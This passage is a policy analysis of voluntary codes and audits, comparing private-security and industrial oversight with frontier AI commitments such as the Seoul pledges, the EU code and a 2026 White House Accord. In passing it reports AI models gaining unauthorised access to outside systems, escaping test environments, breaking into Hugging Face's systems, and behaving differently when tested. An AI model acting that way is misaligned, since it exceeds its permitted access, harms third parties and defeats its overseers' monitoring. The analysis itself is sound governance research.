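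Fear of retaliation could matter just as much. A villager may have to walk past the same armed guard the next day, and an employee who complains may lose his job. ICoCA's figures don't include people who were too afraid to complain, so they can't show how common this is. Local organisations could find out by interviewing people around a random sample of guarded sites. If they heard credible reports of abuse at sites with no complaints, good conduct would not explain why nobody had complained there.

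The increase in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason. All 14 complaints alleged a breach, and ICoCA had ten active concerns about misconduct by personnel, compared with one in 2022. Guards may be behaving worse, or ICoCA may have become better known as it gained companies and local contacts. When a code makes complaining easier, complaints will probably rise at first. If clients punish the body that runs the code for that rise, it would have a reason to keep its complaints procedure obscure.

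### Which checks find the most

The list below ranks five checks by how much they are likely to detect, from most to least. The Gujarat experiment supports ranking assigned auditors above those the firm chooses. The positions of site visits and complaints are a judgment, since no study has compared all five checks on the same firms.

| Check | Finds best | Tends to miss | Cost to members |
|---|---|---|---|
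| 1. Audit by an assigned auditor, with random rechecks | Measurable breaches and false reports | Conduct between visits | A moderate fee, and a high cost for firms with something to hide |
| 2. Unannounced site visits by the code's staff | Conditions on site and gaps between policy and practice | Sites that nobody visits | Dues and staff time |
| 3. Complaints procedure | Particular acts of abuse and unpaid wages | Harm to people who are afraid or do not know where to complain | Little until someone complains |
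| 4. Certification audit by an auditor the firm chooses | Missing policies and procedures | Breaches the firm would rather hide | Often the highest fees |
| 5. Self-assessment | Firms that have stopped cooperating | Anything the firm leaves out | Staff time |

Complaints could rank higher in private security, where the worst breaches are sudden acts of violence that an auditor is unlikely to witness. They would rank lower for pollution that nobody can see or smell.

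A cheaper check can be more effective. ISO 14001 certification can cost tens of thousands of dollars per facility, whereas in Gujarat the accurate audits cost about $420 more per plant than the unreliable ones. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's total cost at about $1,300 per plant, including new pollution equipment, and its benefits at $7,300.

A code could therefore improve its audits without raising fees much by funding them through dues and assigning the auditors itself. INPO already does something similar, since its members fund it but do not choose their inspectors. Companies that rely on a lenient auditor would have the most reason to oppose the change, and some would probably leave.

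## How broad and how enforceable are the voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers have signed four joint commitments since 2023. An outside authority can punish breaches connected with only one of them, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, because it is backed by law. The 2023 White House commitments have 16 signatories and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments have 20, but nobody is responsible for checking compliance with either. The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for an outside auditor and has six signatories. The drop to six resembles what happened when private security companies had to accept oversight, but the Accord contains no penalties, so fear of enforcement probably explains little of the drop.

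| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | May 2024 | July 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
| Adherents | 16, including later signatories | 20, including later signatories | 26 in August 2025, plus xAI for one chapter | 6 |
| Notable absences | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Apple, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Meta, Nvidia, Chinese developers | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, Chinese developers |
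| Main promises | Test models, protect them from theft, report on their abilities and risks | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous | Document models, respect copyright, manage the gravest risks | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | The European Commission's AI Office | An internal team and an auditor the company hires |
| What follows a breach | No set penalty | No set penalty | Possible fines if the company has also broken the law | No set penalty |

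None of the four sets of commitments has a body that companies join and pay dues to, as they do with ICoCA. All the companies in the table are therefore signatories and have no membership that they could lose.

### Who signed which commitment

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only leading developers that signed all four in full.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | Accord 2026 |
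|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple | Yes, in 2024 | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No | No |

The EU code has the most signatories, but many are small European companies that train no frontier models. The Seoul list is shorter but covers frontier AI more widely, with companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, France and China as well as the United States.

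The absence of DeepSeek and Alibaba is hard to interpret. Both signed separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry association in December 2024, so they have not rejected such promises altogether. They may be missing from the other lists because nobody invited them, or because they did not want to sign commitments sponsored by a foreign government.

With so few developers, each absence matters a good deal. Suppose ten companies train frontier models and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 40%. A code that eliminates the risk at six of them lowers it to 19%, while one that halves the risk at all ten lowers it to 22%. A code with fewer members and strict checks could therefore do about as much good as one that covers every developer but has lighter duties, but either code works only if the companies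 change what they do.

### Did companies keep the 2023 promises?

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who copies them run it. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

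*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the scope of the commitments changed between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4, so a company that never caught up with the leaders could have signed it and had almost no obligations. In September the White House changed the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own current best, which gave the later signatories obligations too.

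The government originally planned to follow the companies' voluntary commitments with law. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a White House fact sheet on the first round, announced an executive order and efforts to pass bipartisan legislation. President Biden issued the order, but his successor rescinded it. The commitments remained, without the prospect of regulation that often helps keep companies compliant with a voluntary code.

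#### How the study scored them

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for each item that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had fulfilled. For example, a company that promised to empower its trust and safety team had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

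Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group resolved the rest through discussion. The group attributed the disagreements partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

| Company | Signed | Items met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
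| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% or 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average was 53%. (The study lists Adobe at 37%, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.) Even OpenAI missed five items, including one on reporting its model's limitations.

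The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, so the average fell as the list grew. This could be adverse selection, but it could also be because the White House asked every company for the same things, even though some of the later signatories largely do not develop models. A company that mainly builds products on other firms' models has few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for different kinds of company, which is in line with Gilligan's argument about treaties.

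Early signing probably matters less than it appears. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers that publishes guidance on safety practices. Inflection signed in July 2023 but was not a member, and it scored no better than the weakest September signatories. This test is imperfect, however, because Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

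#### Where the scores were lowest

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure must be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, meeting two of the three items each, so the other two companies that scored above zero must have met one each. That makes 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

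A low score on security is weak evidence of poor security. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. Still, each of the three items was publicly met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible. Meta also had less to protect, because it released the weights of its main models at the time.

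The score on reporting flaws is more damaging. Companies averaged 34% and eight scored zero, although this commitment mostly asked them to offer rewards to outsiders who find problems. Nobody can claim a reward that a company keeps secret, so a lack of public evidence probably means that the company did not do what it promised.

The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images, but half the companies made no models that produce them and received the points anyway. The other eight averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

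All 16 companies joined a forum for sharing information through their membership in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Chemical companies likewise did most where good conduct also served their own interests.

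#### What public evidence can show

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so they may be too low for a company that works carefully but publishes little, and too high for one that publishes a good policy but ignores it. The scoring was also generous in places. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

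The study also has no baseline or comparison group. Some companies were testing their models before July 2023 and would presumably have continued, so a score of 80% does not measure how much the White House changed company behavior. Researchers could not compare signatories with other firms as King and Lenox did, because AI companies had no equivalent reporting duty in 2023.

Wang and colleagues would have liked each company to publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it had done and changed. This would have taken little effort and answered some of the questions about weights and rewards, though it would still have been only a self-report.

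*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including sentencing software in US courts, medical device regulation and the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. Rost considers the laboratories' commitments the weakest design of the six. One test is whether an independent body can observe a developer's conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences. The 2023 commitments created no such body, so they fail this test however well some signatories behaved. Rost developed the framework, was the only rater, and offers the results as hypotheses for others to check.

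### The Seoul commitments and their one deadline

The Seoul commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies signed them at an international summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the level at which risks would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

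The promise to hold back a valuable product is demanding, but each company sets its own threshold for doing so and could set it so high that it never has to hold one back. Signatories also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

Anyone could easily check one part of the promise, which was whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in late 2025, many months after the deadline. That is 60% of the signatories, and the others faced no formal consequence. All the signatories had promised a framework, though some of the missing companies may not have been training models dangerous enough to need one.

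Unlike the companies that signed the private security code in 2010, those that signed in Seoul did not agree on a body to oversee them later. No company on the Seoul list has therefore had to decide whether to accept stricter oversight under the same commitments, and the list cannot show how many would.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU code differs from the others because companies that refuse to sign it still have legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, to document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied to new models since August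 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The code describes one way to meet the duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show the AI Office that their own methods are adequate. A security contractor has a similar choice when a client accepts either ICoCA membership or equivalent proof.

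This changes the joining condition in the earlier example, because a company that stays out must still pay to comply with the law. Suppose a developer would spend 60 to satisfy the law by its own method and 50 by following the code. Signing would save it 10. If the code also made demands beyond the law that cost 15, signing would cost 65 in total, and refusing would save 5. The developer has the same legal duties either way, so its refusal does much less harm than it would under a purely voluntary code.

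#### What the safety chapter adds

The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, probably fewer than ten of the code's signatories. They must write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each such model, and notify the office of serious incidents. They must also normally let independent evaluators test a model. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

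The developer still chooses the evaluator, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. But the AI Office receives the developer's report and can ask questions about it, request information, run its own evaluation of a model and require changes.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a company that departs from the code could try to show that it complied with the Act in another way. It is too early to tell whether the Commission will use these powers against a large developer.

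#### Who refused, and why

Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the EU to delay the law.

The Commission replied that companies outside the code would have to prove their compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny. This reply answers the complaint about uncertainty fairly well, since a developer that follows the code knows what the AI Office expects, while Meta has to persuade the office that another method is good enough. The reply does not answer the complaint about scope. The Act is brief on many points and the code is detailed, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular measure explains the law or adds to it.

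xAI signed the safety and security chapter but rejected the other two. It supported the promotion of AI safety, but thought that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. The Commission answered that xAI would have to show in another way that it met the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Google signed the whole code while warning that some of the rules could slow down European AI or expose trade secrets.

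xAI thus accepted the chapter with outside evaluators and incident reports, and turned down the ones about documents and training data. Kaplan's public statement did not single out evaluators either. Companies do not always give their real reasons, but the known objections are mostly to what the rules demand, not to having someone check. Bernauer and colleagues' point about treaties applies here, since a sponsor that saw only the number of refusals could easily weaken the wrong part of the code.

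The partial signature also shows an advantage of dividing a code into chapters. If xAI had been forced to accept all of the code or none of it, it might have refused the safety chapter too.

### The White House Accord's four layers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Recent incidents had given several of the companies reason to want an agreement. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

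The Accord describes four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
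4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The layers of oversight are sensibly arranged. If the internal team overlooks a fault, the auditor may find it, and if a manager ignores the auditor, the directors will know. INPO escalates its complaints in a similar way, but at Peach Bottom escalation was not enough until the regulator closed the plant.

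#### A commitment or a belief

The signatories called the document a "joint commitment", but in its key sentence they wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* includes a criticism of this wording from someone who worked at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. CFIUS negotiates agreements that the law requires to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the critic says its lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise that uses them. The companies used the firmer word "will" only when they promised to meet regularly and establish standards.

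Others read the text as a real commitment. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories committed to the four layers whether or not the government later turns them into law. A company that signed and then hired no auditor would be embarrassed, but it would be hard to prove in court that the company had not believed what it signed.

#### What the signatories left open

According to the National Law Review, the Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define their independence or specify a testing method. The government does not choose or approve the auditor, and the company does not have to publish the results. The public may therefore have to rely on the company's own statement that it passed.

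This leaves each company free to hire and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced such unreliable reports in Gujarat. A large accounting firm or research organisation may care more about its reputation than a small Indian laboratory did. But it would also have a much larger client to lose and, with only six signatories, few potential replacements.

Without a common standard, one auditor might approve a company's controls after a week of reading policies and interviewing staff, while another might approve them after spending months trying to get a model to evade its monitoring. Buyers and regulators could not compare the results even if they saw them. Airlines avoided this problem because IATA's auditors all used the same standards.

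AI auditors also face a problem that factory inspectors do not. Rost points out that some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. Even an honest auditor with full access could therefore see a model behave well in a test but learn too little about how it behaves in use.

The Accord is just as vague about the role of the board committee. It does not specify what directors must do if the auditor finds a serious problem, such as whether they should delay a release. Directors also have more freedom to act at some companies than at others. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who oppose him can lose their seats. An independent committee may find it easier to object at a company where no executive has that power.

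#### Deadlines, but no new signatories

The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and agreed on the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these dates, citing a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
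| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" for the board committee to meet and review compliance |

The six participants were the same as in September, except that SpaceX replaced xAI, which it had acquired. The announcement, as CNA reported it, named neither an auditor nor a common audit standard.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. It does, in that companies now have a deadline. Like the Accord's deadline, IATA's first deadline required only a contract with an auditor, but an airline that missed it lost its membership. The Accord's companies have nothing comparable to lose, and outsiders will not know whether a company has met the Accord's deadline unless the company names its auditor.

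The order of the dates is also a little odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. The auditors might help write better standards, but they would then be judging their own work. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own.

The Accord has not yet broadened either. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, report that more than a dozen chief executives attended the September meeting, so over half of the companies represented probably did not sign. Some may not train frontier models, and others may not have been asked to sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the text refers to companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them. That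 could include a very large number of businesses, and it is unknown whether any of them will adopt the four layers.

#### Could a breach have consequences anyway?

Before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The signed text includes no consequences and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called the text "morally binding" and wants companies to police themselves.

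Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejected that approach in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act. The record of the 2023 commitments is more mixed. Six companies' accounts, which nobody verified, showed that they had met at least two-thirds of the items. Companies did worst on protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws, and the Accord gives outsiders no better way to see whether companies are doing these things now.

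The signatories may also find it hard to punish one another. Crowell & Moring warns that the signatories' plan to meet and set standards could raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement among the companies to stop dealing with a signatory that failed its audit would probably carry greater legal risk.

The government might supply the missing penalties. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to advise on AI policy and has commissioned a study that includes model control and accountability. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, already contains many of the Accord's ideas, and some states have passed laws on AI audits. Companies have more reason to set up the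 four layers early if they expect such a law than if they expect the president to keep opposing new rules.

Existing law could matter sooner. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation is separate from the Accord, but the same rules could cover false claims about an audit. The FTC could much more easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had passed an independent audit than one that only failed to do what it believes it should. It could not so easily use those rules against a company that hires a lenient auditor and reports the result accurately.

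## Does third-party audit shrink participation in frontier AI safety frameworks?

Third-party audit has not yet shrunk participation in any frontier AI safety code, because no such code is known to have imposed a defined, compulsory audit on existing signatories. The EU code comes closest, but developers knew its rules on outside evaluators before they decided whether to sign. Any forecast must therefore rely on evidence from other industries and on how AI companies have bargained with evaluators since September 2026.

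A purely voluntary code would probably lose some signatories if it required a demanding audit, although the pressure on developers after the incidents of 2026 may keep most of them in. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted outside evaluators in principle and then tried to limit what those evaluators can see or publish, which a list of signatories does not show.

### What an auditor would examine

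In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models. These authors know what developers currently let outsiders see, but their organisations would also gain work if audits became common.

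The auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a developer could otherwise show auditors its safest product while its staff used a riskier one internally, loosen a filter after the test, or protect its public service but leave its training servers exposed.

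Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor accepts without verifying. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. The last column shows what they expected in January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
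| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

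At AAL-1, the auditor tests a particular system and largely accepts what the company says about everything else. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or an obvious gap between a policy and the paperwork, but would miss a system that the company did not mention. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

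At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that customers are using the same model the auditor examined, and asks staff how they really make decisions. These checks can show that a company picked its most flattering results or skipped a step before a release. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying.

An AAL-3 auditor can look into anything and follows major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor could also detect a large undisclosed training run by accounting for the company's computing power. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment but could fail if the company had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

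AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest that the United States and China might need it if they agreed on common safety standards.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A code could therefore have required AAL-2 at most in 2026, and neither level can reliably detect fraud. Participation also depends on the level, because a company that would welcome three weeks of tests might refuse to give auditors access to its internal messages for several years. Asking whether developers will accept "an audit" is therefore not very useful unless the level is specified.

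Even with better access, tests would still have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that evaluations are less accurate when researchers test groups of agents rather than single models. A developer could fairly object to losing its place in a code because of a test that other experts do not trust.

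### What an audit costs a developer

For the largest developers, the audit fee is a minor cost. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That is at least $200 million a year on average, or 200 times the low estimate for an AAL-2 audit. Smaller developers may find the fee harder to pay. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that expensive assessments could exclude them. She has some reason to know, because her firm sells AI assessments.

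Secrecy is a bigger worry. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The information an auditor most needs may be what the company most wants to protect. For example, to find out whether training rewarded a model for deceiving people, an auditor has to know how the company trained it, which would also be useful to a competitor.

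Other industries have ways to limit this risk. Companies planning a merger often let a separate team read confidential files and keep that team away from commercial decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, along with monitored laptops and work on the developer's premises. These measures reduce the chance of a leak, but a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model may still think the risk is too high.

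Delay could also hurt developers. Brundage and colleagues treat a system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. A developer that had to wait two months for an auditor's approval would lose a sixth of that year. Auditors could avoid much of the delay by working while the company trains and tests the model, so the wait depends largely on whether a code forbids release until the audit is finished.

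An unfavourable finding could be the most damaging part of an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general has described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control". A company in that position may not want an auditor to record further weaknesses that a court could later read. Reuters reports that the leading developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations, and a bad audit could frighten investors.

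A good audit could instead increase participation. It might help a developer show in court that it took reasonable care, or find a fault before it causes an expensive incident. As in other industries, the developers that refuse audits may be the ones that most need them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training and talk to the people building it, whereas most outside evaluators only test a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company.

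Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and safeguards through its specialist AI business, Faculty. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Accenture's independence from Anthropic is open to question. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that it wants pooled or government money to replace this arrangement in the long term. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant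 business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would probably not meet.

Anthropic has also discussed a role for METR, which would pay for its own work. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field has so few experts that almost any qualified evaluator will have some connection a critic can point to.

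OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI approves staff contacts in advance |
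| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not stated | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such work |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training and help to correct faults | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

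The assessors can see much that ordinary evaluators cannot, including unreleased models and training data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in conversation with an employee, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

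This is still much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

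Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. That may be a reasonable security measure, but it lets OpenAI keep out researchers known for asking awkward questions.

The agreements fall somewhere between assurance levels AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's four months and its access to training data fit AAL-2. But AAL-2 also involves examining how the company makes decisions, and thezvi points out that none of the four assessments mainly tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI skipped a promised test before releasing a model, the assessors might not find out.

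Three OpenAI employees who worked on safety lost their jobs in October, a few weeks before the company signed these agreements. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may say less to an assessor, even one with permission to speak to them.

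### Signs that audits put developers off

Some of the best evidence for a trade-off between audit and participation comes from evaluators. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

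An auditor in a strictly voluntary system has to consider whether the company will invite it back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings. They said they had changed the report's tone and emphasis after feedback from OpenAI but had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. Still, these two well-regarded nonprofits thought participation was fragile enough to affect what they wrote.

The dispute over publication supports the same conclusion. Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Both had supported editorial independence in September. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators'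 reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Anthropic's framework shows how competition can weaken a promise even when no company leaves a code. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

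This change does not show that Anthropic would refuse an audit requirement, because the pledge to pause was not one. But a company unwilling to pause while its rivals carried on might object to a long audit for the same reason. Anthropic also still had a published framework after the change, so the number of companies with frameworks stayed the same.

The White House Accord is more ambiguous evidence. Its six signatories agreed to an outside auditor but not on what an audit is. They may have signed because the text left them that freedom, in which case a strict definition would drive some of them away. They may also have wanted to respond quickly to public alarm and settle the details later. The clearest test would be whether a signatory stays after the group adopts a common standard it dislikes.

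Accepting audits may also put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals do not accept them. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation would do this to responsible developers while leaving the public exposed to the weakest companies. A developer with this worry has a reason to wait until its rivals commit, and its rivals may be waiting for the same reason.

### Reasons to expect developers to stay

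Frontier developers are few and famous, so people would notice if one, such as Google or Meta, left a well-known AI code or refused an audit that its rivals had accepted. A small security contractor, by contrast, could leave ICoCA without anyone outside the industry hearing about it.

The September pledges suggest that stricter oversight can spread by imitation. Amodei offered something no rival had asked for, and Altman matched it almost immediately rather than advertising OpenAI as the company that would keep evaluators out. OpenAI's later terms were weaker than its pledge, but it still gave outsiders more access than before, though no law required it.

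The incidents of 2026 also gave developers a shared problem. Brundage and colleagues compare the risk to Three Mile Island, but nuclear utilities hardly competed at the time, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. An AI company might gain business from a rival's accident if customers thought only the rival was careless. The comparison works better for a disaster so serious that governments restrict the whole industry.

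#### Laws that require or reward audits

As with the EU code, a developer that refused to join a voluntary code would still have to obey the law. If a state required audits of all developers and the code accepted those audits, joining would no longer require an extra one, so participation could rise.

Illinois's SB 315 takes this direct route by requiring outside audits of large frontier developers. Two California proposals from 2025 would have worked differently. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and let members of the public report auditors' misconduct.

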